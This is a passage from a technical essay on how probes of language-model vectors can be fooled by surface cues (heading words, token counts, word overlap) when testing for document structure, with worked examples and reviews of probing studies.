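Comparing the two types would help more, because all true siblings in the imagined paper have the same type. The rule "yes if the types match" scores about 70%. But a probe that only adds up a contribution from each unit cannot apply this rule, for the same reason that it cannot check whether two parents match. It can still apply "yes if both are paragraphs", which scores about 62%. The untrained controls score 58.36% and 57.41% on the sibling task, so a weak type cue could be enough to explain these scores.

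Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019), in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, found the same restriction on another task. Their classifier had to decide whether six sentences formed a coherent passage or included one from elsewhere. A linear classifier on the six joined vectors was 52.0% accurate, close to guessing. Adding a hidden layer, which can combine features of several sentences, raised accuracy to 61.0%.

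### Pairs with matching types

Researchers can remove the type cue by choosing false pairs with the same types as the true ones. For every true pair of a subsection heading and a paragraph, the test would include a false pair of the same two types from the same paper. In the small paper on night-shift nurses, "Data" with U6 is a true pair, and "Data" with U10, a results paragraph, can be the false one. Any rule based only on the two types then scores 50%, because it gives the same answers for true and false pairs.

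A stricter version also balances the individual units. It takes two true pairs and swaps their second units, so "Data" with U6 and "Errors After Short Sleep" with U10 become the false pairs "Data" with U10 and "Errors After Short Sleep" with U6. Every unit appears once in a true pair and once in a false one. The probe gains nothing from recognizing a heading that looks like a typical parent, since that heading raises the scores of both its true pair and its false pair.

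Research on word meaning shows that such pairs can make a large difference. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, tested classifiers for hypernymy, the relation between a word and a more general one, such as "salmon" and "animal". The classifier that best separated hypernym pairs from random noun pairs used the joined vectors of the two words, much as the probe for parenthood does. Its average precision among its 100 highest-ranked pairs was 0.995, where 1 is perfect.

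They then added 139 false pairs in which the second word was a hypernym of some other word, such as "salmon" and "weapon". The classifier wrongly accepted 121 of them, and its average precision fell to 0.575. It had mostly learned which words are typical hypernyms. A measure that compared the contexts of the two words, without training on labelled pairs, scored slightly higher than before, rising from 0.818 to 0.882.

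Headings play roughly the same role in the parent task as general words do in hypernymy, so a probe trained on easy false pairs might fail in the same way. The drop may not be the same size, though, because Shwartz and colleagues added the difficult pairs only to the test data, and a classifier that had seen such pairs in training might have learned to use other information. They also report that, on a dataset in which each word occurs only once in each position, classifiers did worse than on other datasets but still clearly better than chance, so the word vectors gave them some information beyond a list of memorised words.

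For document structure, matched pairs would be best in both training and testing. A low score from the 2024 study's linear probe would still be ambiguous, because the vectors might identify each unit's parent in a form that this probe cannot compare. Adding a probe with a hidden layer, or one that multiplies the two vectors, would help distinguish missing information from a weak probe.

### Sentences without headings

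Ordinary sentences also contain clues to which section they come from. In one task from DiscoEval, a set of tests introduced by Chen and colleagues, a classifier uses the vector of one sentence from a scientific paper to predict whether it comes from the abstract. The researchers give "Empirically" as an example of a word that usually occurs in the abstract or introduction. They removed sentences that were too easy to classify, such as equations. They also excluded introductions and conclusions because those sections resemble abstracts and would have made the task harder.

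On this two-way choice, BERT-Large vectors gave 80.4% accuracy. Skip-thought, an older encoder that learns by predicting neighbouring sentences, gave 77.5%, and InferSent, which learns from sentence pairs labelled for logical inference, gave 62.2%. The type of training matters, but these scores do not show how accurate a classifier could be using words alone.

In a second task, Chen and colleagues took five consecutive sentences, moved one of them to the front and asked for its original position. Chance is 20%. Their baseline encoder reached 47.3% with all five sentences and 43.2% with only the moved sentence, so it could achieve 85% of its gain over chance without comparing sentences. The opening sentence of an abstract or a story tends to be recognizable on its own. A human annotator scored between 76% and 94% on this task, depending on the source of the text, while BERT-Large scored between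 47% and 63%, so BERT-Large left a good deal of the ordering information unused.

The Spanish counterpart to DiscoEval includes a simple word-vector baseline, which DiscoEval lacks. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2022) uses Sent2Vec, which averages vectors for words and short phrases and has no layers that process context. The section task is to distinguish a news article's subhead from a sentence in its body. The table shows Sent2Vec's gain over chance as a share of the best model's gain.

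| Task | Chance | Sent2Vec | Best model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section: subhead or body | 50% | 70.88% | 78.42% | 73% |
| Position among five sentences | 20% | 36.49% | 43.21% | 71% |

Simple word vectors therefore achieve most of what the larger models achieve on both tasks. These shares are not directly comparable with those for LED and LongT5, because the word vectors cover every word in the sentence, unlike the input embeddings in the document-structure study. The shares also depend on how good the best model is, and neither score is high in absolute terms.

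Later results suggest that predicting sentence position and predicting sections call for different abilities. *SLM* (2020) describes a model that learns by putting shuffled sentences back in order. It improved on the previous best model by 12.7 points on sentence position but gained relatively little on section prediction. Training on order helps a model compare sentences, which is of little use for recognising the style of a single sentence.

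### When heading words are legitimate evidence

There is a good argument that heading words are a legitimate cue for a model to use, since authors write headings to show how a text is organised. Buchmann and colleagues chose to study document structure as "the direct author expression of textual organization". Human readers also recognise "Methods" as a section heading by its wording.

The validation by Verdi and colleagues supports this reply. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. Human annotators, who could read the text of each section, had an alpha of 0.61 with one another. The rules, which used little more than the headings, had an alpha of 0.58 with the humans. The heading therefore often contains most of the information a careful reader would use to identify a section's role.

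The reply works well for node type. A probe that labels "Introduction" a section heading is right for a good reason, and the label describes the unit's function. But the score cannot show that the model's layers derived the type from the surrounding document, because the heading word was already in the input embeddings.

Heading words are a much weaker cue for relations between text units than for a unit's type. Knowing that "Data" is a heading shows that it can have children, but not which paragraphs they are. That depends on position, because a heading's children are the paragraphs between it and the next heading at the same or a higher level. A probe that accepts "Data" as the parent of any paragraph is using a real signal of the unit's type without identifying which paragraphs belong to it.

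Descriptive headings help distinguish these cases. A reader can tell from its position and the text that follows that "Errors After Short Sleep" is a subsection of the results, but a list of stock words would not identify it. If researchers reported node-type accuracy separately for stock and descriptive headings, a large lead for the trained model on descriptive headings would be better evidence of contextualisation than the overall score of 93.98%.

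## Token counts and the length of a unit

Headings are short and paragraphs are long, so a token count separates them in most papers. Length also predicts structure among units of the same type, because a unit with more parts usually has more words. A sentence with five clauses tends to be longer than a sentence with one, and its grammatical tree tends to be deeper.

In the night-shift paper, length even predicts depth. A simple rule assigns depth 1 to a single token, depth 3 to 80 tokens or more, and depth 2 to anything in between. This rule is correct for eight of the ten units below the title, while always guessing the most common depth is correct for four. It fails on U2, a long paragraph near the top of the tree, and on "Data", a one-word heading further down.

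### How length reaches the vectors

The probes in the 2024 study see only a unit's first and last tokens, but in LED that is enough to work out its length. LED adds a position vector e(p) to the token at position p. If there is a direction w along which these vectors grow roughly in step with position, a linear probe can put the weights −w on the first token and +w on the last:

w·e(last) − w·e(first) ≈ k (last − first)

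where k is a constant. In the night-shift paper, U6 runs from token 120 to token 239, a gap of 119, while the gap for "Data" is 0. This takes some precision in a long document. Between positions 12,000 and 12,119 the same gap is only 1% of either number, and small irregularities in the position vectors could hide it.

The task is easier when the model reads each unit in isolation. Every unit then starts at the same position, so the last token's position alone gives the length, as Buchmann and colleagues noted. The isolated-unit control therefore removes the surrounding text but also makes this surface cue easier to read.

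Length reaches a probe by a different route when the researcher averages the token vectors, as Zhong and colleagues do for reasoning steps. Let the word vectors be independent, with d dimensions, a shared mean μ and variance σ² in each dimension. The average of n of them then has an expected squared norm of

‖μ‖² + dσ²/n

If μ is close to zero, the average of four word vectors has about half the norm of a single one, and the average of 100 has about a tenth. With a larger μ, the norm levels off sooner as the unit grows.

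A linear probe cannot compute a norm directly, because a norm depends on the squares of the coordinates. But it can still pick up token count from the direction of the average, even after every vector is rescaled to norm 1. As n grows, the random parts cancel and the average points closer to the direction of μ.

Word variety matters here, and length matters only because longer texts tend to be more varied. Repeating a sentence doubles the length of the text but leaves the average of its fixed word vectors unchanged. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) makes a similar argument about text-embedding models, whose vectors are closer together for long texts. Its theoretical results suggest that pooling and changes of meaning within the text may cause this effect, which researchers commonly attribute to length.

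The table shows where each route exists.

| Route | LED | LongT5 | Decoders with rotary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and last position | In the input embeddings | Only if the layers compute it | Only if the layers compute it |
| Last position of an isolated unit | In the input embeddings | Only if the layers compute it | Only if the layers compute it |
| Norm or direction of an average | Only if the probe uses averages | Only if the probe uses averages | Only if the probe uses averages |

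### Position in models that do not store it

A model with relative positions can compute a good deal about length in its layers. In experiments by Lequeu and colleagues, small encoders of this kind represented fairly well how far a token was through its segment.

Decoders have another source of position information, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly, the second token gives the start token an attention weight of 1/2 and the hundredth gives it 1/100, so the weight reveals the position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a decoder without position encoding can recover absolute positions in its first layer. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

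In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains in trained models with rotary positions, after accounting for relative distance. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share was 0.296 for the first five tokens, 0.032 for tokens 13 to 25, and 0.003 beyond token 200.

Absolute position is therefore clearest at the very start of a text. This suggests that a probe on such a decoder can read the length of a short isolated unit more easily than that of a unit deep inside a document. This is only an inference, since Ruscio and colleagues studied attention scores, not what a probe can read from token vectors.

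A trained decoder can also count explicitly where counting improves its predictions. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to get a character count, then estimates the distance to the edge of the line. Their result concerns lines, but it shows that a model can represent length without position vectors in its input.

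### Sentence length as a probing target

Some of the earliest probing studies tried to predict sentence length. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) sorted Wikipedia sentences into eight length bands and trained classifiers to predict the band from a sentence vector. Always choosing the band with the most sentences would give 20.1% accuracy. With vectors from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, the classifiers reached between 82% and 87% when the vectors had enough dimensions.

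Plain averages of word vectors gave accuracies between 45% and 65%, which surprised the researchers. To check whether certain words indicated the length, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly. They then plotted the norm of the average against sentence length and found that it shrank as sentences grew, as the formula above predicts.

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) included length among ten probing tasks, with lengths grouped into six bands. Averaged word vectors reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 20.0% for always choosing the same band. Three encoders with random weights and different architectures scored 36.7%, 73.3% and 90.3%, so a network can preserve length without training. Accuracy on length declined as encoders learned to translate.

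Conneau and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. Since depth rises with length, they sampled sentences so that the two were no longer correlated. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, the lowest in the dataset. A classifier given only the length then scored 18.1%, barely above the 17.9% for always choosing the most common depth.

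This controlled for length but not for other cues. Averaged word vectors, which contain no information about word order, still scored 37.1% on depth, and the best encoder that had not been trained to produce parse trees scored 52.3%. The researchers suspect that the averages reflect abstract features of the words, such as their parts of speech.

*Probing Representations for Document-level Event Extraction* (Wang, Du and Cardie, 2023) applied length probes to whole news reports about attacks and kidnappings. The probes predicted the number of words, in ten bands, and the number of events, in three. The standard BERT-base model scored 65.5% on words and 63.5% on events. After training in GTT, an event-extraction system, the encoder scored lower on words (58.6%) but higher on events (68.3%). If the event probe had relied only on length, the two scores would probably have risen or fallen together.

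Wang and colleagues also reported event accuracy separately for short, medium and long reports. For GTT it was 68.7%, 67.0% and 68.7%, so the probe was about equally accurate at every length. Each length group still needs its own baseline, because if most short reports describe a single event, a probe could do well on them by always answering "one".

### Two ways to hold length constant

A partial correlation measures how well two quantities agree once a third has explained what it can. To remove length, a researcher fits one straight line that predicts the true label from the token count, and another that predicts the probe's output from the token count. The part of each that its line does not explain is the residual, and the partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. With p for the probe's output, y for the true label and n for length, it equals

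(r_py − r_pn r_yn) / √((1 − r_pn²)(1 − r_yn²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation.

In an invented example, a probe predicts the number of parts in each of six sentences. The fitted line is 1 + 0.2 × tokens in both cases.

| Sentence | Tokens | True count | Prediction | Residual of count | Residual of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
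| C | 20 | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 20 | 6 | 6 | +1 | +1 |
| E | 30 | 6 | 8 | −1 | +1 |
| F | 30 | 8 | 6 | +1 | −1 |

The probe contains some information that length lacks, although it correlates less well with the true count (0.82) than the token count does (0.85). After controlling for length, the residuals agree for four sentences and disagree for two, which gives a partial correlation of 0.33.

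Exact-length pairs test the same thing without fitting a line. The researcher takes every pair of sentences with the same number of tokens but different true counts, and checks whether the probe gives the higher prediction to the one with the higher true count. In the example, the probe orders two of the three such pairs correctly (A and B, C and D) but reverses E and F, so it scores 67%. Chance is 50%, and the token count cannot order any of the pairs.

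### Counting propositions

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) applied both tests to the number of propositions in a sentence, a property closely tied to length. A proposition is a minimal, self-contained unit of meaning. For example, "The tired nurse made two errors" might yield one proposition about the nurse being tired and another about the errors.

The study used 6,093 Wikipedia sentences. Three annotators divided each sentence into propositions, and one of the three divisions was marked as the reference. The average sentence had 4.18 propositions. Linear probes were trained on 5,062 sentences and tested on 539, using vectors from three text-embedding models: MiniLM (a small model from 2021) and two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding (from 2025). The probes were compared with the token count and two rule-based counters, CPIDR, which is based on parts of speech, and one that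 counts predicates, mainly verbs.

All correlations in the table use ranks.

| Predictor | Correlation with human count | With length partialled out | Equal-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM probe | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B probe | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 4B probe | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | undefined |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
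| Predicate count | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

The token count has a higher raw correlation than two of the three probes, and higher than the correlation between human annotators (0.735). A probe can therefore match human agreement on this task by measuring only length.

With length partialled out, the token count drops to −0.042. This follows by construction because the token count is itself a measure of length, so only the results for the other predictors are informative. The probes stay between 0.40 and 0.49, and the lowest bound of their confidence intervals is 0.317. The two rule-based counters have no useful signal left, although their designers meant them to measure content.

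The 2,341 equal-length pairs support the same conclusion, since the probes ordered 67% to 71% of them correctly. The confidence intervals for these figures are probably too narrow, because Li and colleagues computed them by resampling pairs as if the pairs were independent. The pairs come from only 539 sentences, so each sentence appears in nearly nine pairs on average.

The probes' advantage over the token count is largest for long sentences. For sentences of at least 36 tokens, the token count's correlation falls to 0.456, while the MiniLM probe still reaches 0.724. But the probes also underestimate the number of propositions in long sentences, by 1.5 to 2.3 on average in the longest tenth (48 to 98 tokens).

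### The retracted pilot

Li and colleagues ran a pilot on 48 sentences and later withdrew its regression results. In the pilot, the 2021 model appeared to have almost no signal beyond length, with a partial correlation of 0.14 against 0.58 for a modern model. Whitening, which rescales the vectors so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally, also appeared necessary, as it raised the partial correlation from 0.44 to 0.58.

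Both conclusions came from a flaw in the method. The researchers had far fewer sentences than dimensions, and they computed the whitening from all 48 sentences, including the one held out for each test. The geometry of the whitened vectors then lets the regression come close to the held-out sentence's label, whatever the vectors represent.

The pilot's results reversed when the training set was large and whitening was computed from that set alone. The 2021 model then had the highest partial correlation of the three, and whitening lowered the scores of both Qwen3 models. The pilot had controlled for length, so its failure shows that controlling for length correctly does not fix a test with leaked labels.

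### What partialling and matching leave behind

Partialling out length assumes that its relationship with structure is linear, and many such relationships are not. On the night-shift paper, for example, a probe can separate headings from paragraphs perfectly by applying the ten-token threshold. Its outputs then equal the labels, so the residuals are identical and the partial correlation is 1, even though the probe uses only length. Using ranks, as Li and colleagues do, straightens many steadily rising curves but not a step.

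Exact-length pairs avoid this problem, because any function of the token count, curved or not, gives the same value for both members of a pair. But the pairs control only the count that the researcher matched. Two sentences with 20 words each can still differ in the number of characters, or in the number of tokens that another model's tokeniser produces.

Matching also requires units of equal length with different labels, and these can be rare. Every heading in the night-shift paper is shorter than its shortest paragraph, so the node-type task would have no pairs. In a large collection, a few long headings would match a few one-line paragraphs, but these would not be typical headings or paragraphs. Matching is more promising for depth, where a researcher could compare paragraphs of equal length at different levels of the outline.

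Both methods can also underestimate how much structure the vectors represent. Adding a proposition usually requires adding words, so the propositions themselves cause part of the correlation with length. In the test sentences, length accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the ranked counts (0.810² ≈ 0.66). A perfect proposition counter would still have a partial correlation of 1, but a good, imperfect one is measured only on the remaining third, where the same errors lower the correlation more. The probes' partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 may therefore understate how well the vectors represent the number of propositions.

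### Projecting out a length direction

Partialling corrects the probe's outputs. Another approach is to remove length from the vectors before training the probe. The researcher finds a direction u, with norm 1, that tracks length, and subtracts each vector's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Three invented units of 10, 20 and 30 tokens, with vectors (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), illustrate the projection and its limits. The first coordinate rises with length, so u is (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). These vectors have no correlation with length, but a probe can still pick out the 20-token unit because the original vectors lay on a curve and the projection removed only one of its dimensions.

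Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts on curved, low-dimensional surfaces, so removing a single direction would probably leave part of such a count in place.

If u points along the covariance between the vectors and length, no linear regression can predict length from the projected vectors of the same data. Taking u from the weights of a regression that predicts length does not guarantee this, because other directions may still correlate with length.

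Pradhan and Goley (2026) used the regression method in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They faced the same problem with length, although they were not studying text structure. They gave language models workplace conversations in which several sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source described a suitable statistical method, and in others it used technical jargon that did not fit the problem. They trained a linear probe on OLMo 3.1 32B to tell these two kinds of conversation apart in one subject area, then tested it on another.

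The versions with jargon were shorter on average in all three subject areas. A classifier given only the length reached an AUC of 0.81, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Projecting out the length direction lowered the probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.79, which left about 69% of its margin over chance (0.5). The length classifier's AUC is not directly comparable with the probe's, because the researchers trained and tested that classifier within the same subject areas.

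The results by subject suggest that the projection removed information about the method itself as well as a length cue. In the venture-capital conversations, the two versions differed by only five tokens on average, and length alone distinguished them no better than chance, so a probe trained on them had little opportunity to learn a length cue. Yet after the projection, its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.80 on the marketing conversations and from 0.93 to 0.72 on the public-health ones. The AUC of a probe trained on marketing and tested on venture capital rose from 0.84 to 0.91, perhaps because the probe had learned a length cue in marketing that did not carry over.

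A projection can also remove too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets, projected out the direction that a probe had found, and trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. If a vector stores the same quantity in two coordinates and the first probe uses only one of them, the second probe can use the other. Similarly, Ruscio and colleagues projected out the direction that best predicted a token's position in Llama-3.2-1B, and this reduced the trace of absolute position in attention by only 3%.

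Jiang recommends repeating the projection until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the result with the removal of equally many random directions, because removing enough directions does damage whichever ones they are. The equivalent check for length is to train a new length probe on the projected vectors. If this probe still predicts token counts well, the structural probe can still use length. Even if the new probe fails, the vectors may still encode length nonlinearly, and removing more directions may also remove some real structure.

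## Word overlap between two text units

Word overlap is a property of a pair of units, so unlike heading words and token counts, which are clues to one unit at a time, it could reveal a relation that neither unit shows by itself. In the night-shift paper, the word "wristbands" occurs only in U6 and U7, which suggests that these two paragraphs belong together. Buchmann and colleagues list overlap among the cues that may have helped the probes on their untrained models, but they did not measure it. Whether a probe can use overlap depends on how it combines the two units' vectors.

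### Why related units share words

Linguists use the term lexical cohesion for links between words that help hold a text together. Halliday and Hasan described it in *Cohesion in English* (1976), and almost half of the links they analysed there were lexical. They distinguish reiteration, in which a writer repeats a word or replaces it with a synonym or a more general term, from collocation, in which two words tend to occur together, as "sleep" and "fatigue" do. A count of shared words captures only exact repetition, so it misses the link between "fatigue" in U2 and "sleep" in U6.

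Repetition alone can still reveal a good deal about how a text is organised. Hearst (1997), in *TextTiling*, used it to divide magazine articles into subtopics. The method assumes that a subtopic has its own vocabulary, much of which changes when the next one begins. It ignores 898 very common words, reduces the others to their roots, and compares the blocks of text on either side of each possible boundary. If c₁(t) and c₂(t) are the numbers of times that word t occurs in the two blocks, the score is

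score = Σₜ c₁(t) c₂(t) / √(Σₜ c₁(t)² · Σₜ c₂(t)²)

which is 0 when the blocks share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Hearst also tried giving more weight to words that are rare in other documents, but plain counts seemed more robust.

A dip in the word-overlap score marks a possible boundary. The depth of a dip is the rise to the nearest peak on the left plus the rise to the nearest peak on the right. For example, if the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and climbs back to 0.5, the depth is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The method keeps the dips that are deep for that text and moves each one to a paragraph break.

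Seven readers marked the topic changes in 12 articles, and Hearst reports that the method's boundaries corresponded well to theirs. The articles had little explicit structure, and Hearst removed the few headings that two of them contained. The result therefore measures agreement with the topic changes readers perceive, which may differ from an author's outline. The method also produces a flat sequence of segments, so it doesn't show which segments belong under others.

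A probe for relations has less information than TextTiling because it receives two units without their neighbours. Some words recur throughout a text and indicate only its main topic, as "life" and "moon" do in Hearst's example, an article about life on Earth and other planets. These words raise the overlap of almost every pair of units. TextTiling largely avoids this problem by detecting dips relative to the surrounding scores.

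*Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* (1997) argues that relying on repeated words may limit precision, because word counts miss subtler ways in which concepts recur. Morris and Hirst had earlier used a thesaurus to link related words, but when Hearst tried a version of their method on longer texts, words with several meanings often created false links.

### Overlap in the night-shift paper

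A simple measure of overlap comes from Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. For two texts with sets of distinct words A and B, it is

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

or the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. Using the content words listed for the invented paper, U6 and U7 share two of three words, so their overlap is 0.67. The table covers all 45 pairs of units below the title.

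| Pairs | Number | Pairs that share a word | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 5 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Not siblings | 40 | 9 | 0.14 |
| Siblings, paragraphs only | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Not siblings, paragraphs only | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Parent and child | 7 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Not parent and child | 38 | 7 | 0.10 |

Word overlap does not generally help find siblings in this example, because four of the five sibling pairs include at least one heading and share no words. "Introduction", "Methods" and "Results" are siblings because they name different parts of the paper. The only sibling pair made up of two paragraphs has high overlap, but U6 and U10 overlap just as much despite being in different sections. Both mention sleep and data, which are topics of the whole paper.

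At least in this small invented example, word overlap is more useful for detecting parent-child pairs, because descriptive headings tend to repeat words from the text below them. But the overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which unit is the parent.

Length also affects the measure. A one-word heading scores either 0 or 1, and a longer paragraph is more likely to contain that word by chance. The heading "Data" scores 1 with U10, although U10 is a results paragraph. Hearst used equal-sized stretches of text instead of real sentences because the number of shared words depends on how long the two texts are.

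### Which probes can read overlap

A linear layer on two joined vectors adds up a contribution from each unit, so it cannot check whether the parents of two units match. The same limit applies to a shared topic, a shared word or anything else that two units might have in common. If the vectors identify only each unit's topic, A or B, the scores always satisfy

s(A, A) + s(B, B) = s(A, B) + s(B, A)

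where s(x, y) is the score for a first unit on topic x and a second unit on topic y. Two positive scores on the left and none on the right are therefore impossible.

With two topics, the probe can still get three of the four pairs right. With more topics, it can assign each one a different number and answer "yes" whenever the first unit's number is at least as high as the second's. This rule accepts every same-topic pair and wrongly accepts half of the others, so it scores 75% on a balanced test. If all topics are equally common and every mixed pair occurs equally often in both orders, no additive rule can do better, because it must get at least one of the four pairs wrong for any two topics.

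The limit no longer applies if the test always presents units in reading order, because the reversed pairs never occur. A probe could then rely on the usual order of topics, such as methods before results, without detecting a match.

The squared-distance probe does not have this restriction. Multiplying out its formula gives

‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² = ‖Bh₁‖² + ‖Bh₂‖² − 2 (Bh₁)·(Bh₂)

and the last term multiplies the two vectors together. Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are lists with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, 1 if the unit contains the word and 0 if it does not, and that B leaves them unchanged. The dot product h₁·h₂ is then the number of shared words. Each squared length is the number of distinct words in a unit, so the squared distance is the number of words that occur in only one of the two units.

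Normalising the vectors to length 1 makes the first two terms constant, so the squared distance is 2 minus twice the dot product. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity. The table shows both versions for five pairs from the night-shift paper.

| Pair | Shared words | Squared distance | Squared distance, normalised | True path length |
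|---|---|---|---|---|
| U5 and U6 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 |
| U6 and U7 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| U1 and U3 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| U4 and U6 | 0 | 6 | 2.00 | 3 |
| U6 and U10 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 6 |

Four of the pairs have the same squared distance before normalisation, although their true path lengths range from 1 to 6. The headings "Introduction" and "Methods" are close only because they are short. Normalisation corrects for length, but it leaves U6 as close to U10 as to U7. Training B can improve the fit by giving some words more weight than others. For example, a large weight on "wristbands" would move U6 away from U10 without changing its distance from U7.

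Averages of word vectors behave similarly. The dot product of two averages is the mean of the dot products between every word in one unit and every word in the other. A word that occurs in both units contributes the squared length of its vector, which is usually larger than the dot product of two unrelated words. In Hewitt and Manning's experiment, the units are single words. If their vectors contain neither context nor position, two occurrences of the same word have a predicted distance of zero for any B, even if they are far apart in the tree.

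A linear map on the absolute difference of two vectors can also detect word overlap, because a difference of zero in a coordinate means that the vectors agree there. Zhong and colleagues use this form for reasoning steps. A probe with a hidden layer can detect overlap too, given enough training examples.

### What the untrained controls could use

The probes in the document-structure study are linear layers on the joined vectors of two units, so they can use word overlap only if the encoder has already compared the units and stored the result in at least one of their vectors.

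The probe cannot use word overlap in the isolated-unit control. The encoder reads each unit without the other, so the score is a sum of two separate contributions, however sophisticated the encoder is. LED's parent score with isolated units must therefore come only from separate clues about each unit, such as its type or its usual place in a paper. With the full document, the probe may use overlap, but its score is less than a point higher.

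Word overlap is hard to detect in the untrained control for two reasons. The input embeddings of the first and last tokens usually don't include the shared word. Even when they do, as in a paragraph that begins with "Data" under the heading "Data", a linear layer on the joined vectors cannot check for a match.

The random layers might remove the first obstacle, although this is an inference from the architecture that Buchmann and colleagues did not test. With small random weights, an attention step gives similar weight to every token within reach, so each token receives roughly an average of the surrounding text. The vector of a paragraph's first token would then contain faint traces of the words that follow it. It would also contain traces of words from neighbouring units, so two vectors might be similar because their units are close together in the text.

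Random layers are less likely to remove the second obstacle. Attention multiplies pairs of token vectors, but with a random weight matrix, two copies of the same word would get a high score for some words and a low score for others. The small network in each layer could combine traces of words from both units nonlinearly, and a linear probe might find a useful combination among the many random ones. However, some token would have to be able to attend to both units, and the signal would probably be weak.

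However, random layers sometimes help. In Hewitt and Manning's experiment, passing word vectors through an untrained network more than doubled the share of correct edges. That task favours links between neighbouring words, and mixing the vectors makes those links easier to find, so the gain does not show that random layers can compare vocabulary. The probes on untrained LED and LongT5 also put most of their weight on the first layer, which suggests that the later layers were of little use to them.

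Overlap therefore probably contributed little to the untrained scores. This fits the controls' low scores on the sibling task. Their scores on the parent task are much higher, but unit type explains those better.

Overlap is a more plausible cue in the trained models. Attention can learn to find earlier occurrences of a word, so a paragraph's vector could include information about whether its words also occur in the heading above. One way to check this is to compute the overlap of every test pair in the released data, then compare the probe's accuracy on high-overlap and low-overlap pairs of the same types. If accuracy differed between the two groups only when the model was given the full document, this would suggest that the layers had compared the units.

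### Evidence from trained models

The best-known early evidence that language models rely on word overlap comes from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test set that includes pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the overlap is 100%.

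Bandel and colleagues used HANS to compare models of different sizes after short and long training on an ordinary inference dataset. After one pass through the training data, BERT-base was right on 97.3% of the pairs where high overlap suggested the correct answer and 3.6% of those where it was misleading. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model, scored 99.6% and 92.4% after six passes. The best model was right on only 42.0% of similarly misleading pairs in a paraphrase test.

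These models are old, and the researchers trained them fully on the task instead of fitting probes to frozen vectors. The most relevant finding for probing is that the problem hardly showed in ordinary test scores. When training increased from one pass to six, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.5% on the standard inference test and from 3.6% to 43.5% on the misleading pairs.

Rizwan and colleagues looked for similar effects in the vectors of newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They used sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. An invented example is "A black dog lies beside a white cat", with the paraphrase "Next to the white cat is a dog with black fur" and the distractor "A white dog lies beside a black cat". A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each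 other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, this would happen a third of the time.

Word overlap caused failures throughout the models, though less often in the later layers. Two models trained specifically to produce text embeddings were nearly perfect on one dataset, where the distractors mainly changed a name. On a harder dataset, they struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the example of the dog and the cat.

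Rizwan and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify each token from its vector. This was easy in the early layers, hardest around the middle of the model, and somewhat easier in later layers. Most of the overlap failures also occurred in the middle layers. Failing to decode the words at some layer therefore does not rule out overlap as a cue, because a vector can remain sensitive to shared words that a linear probe can't easily identify.

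Averaging the vectors of all tokens usually gave fewer failures than using only the last token, especially on the dataset with changed names. This is reassuring for probes that average over a unit, since averaging might seem the more vulnerable choice.

These results use plain distances, without a trained matrix B. A probe for structure could learn to ignore the directions that encode word identity if its training data included unrelated pairs with high word overlap. The distractors also share most of their sentence structure with the original, so the failures may not come from shared words alone.

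*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* involves a different kind of overlap, between the training sentences and the test sentences. The study covers 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Its probe is the difference between the average vector of grammatical sentences and that of ungrammatical ones. For each model, the researchers fitted this probe on each of 40 sets of sentences and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations.

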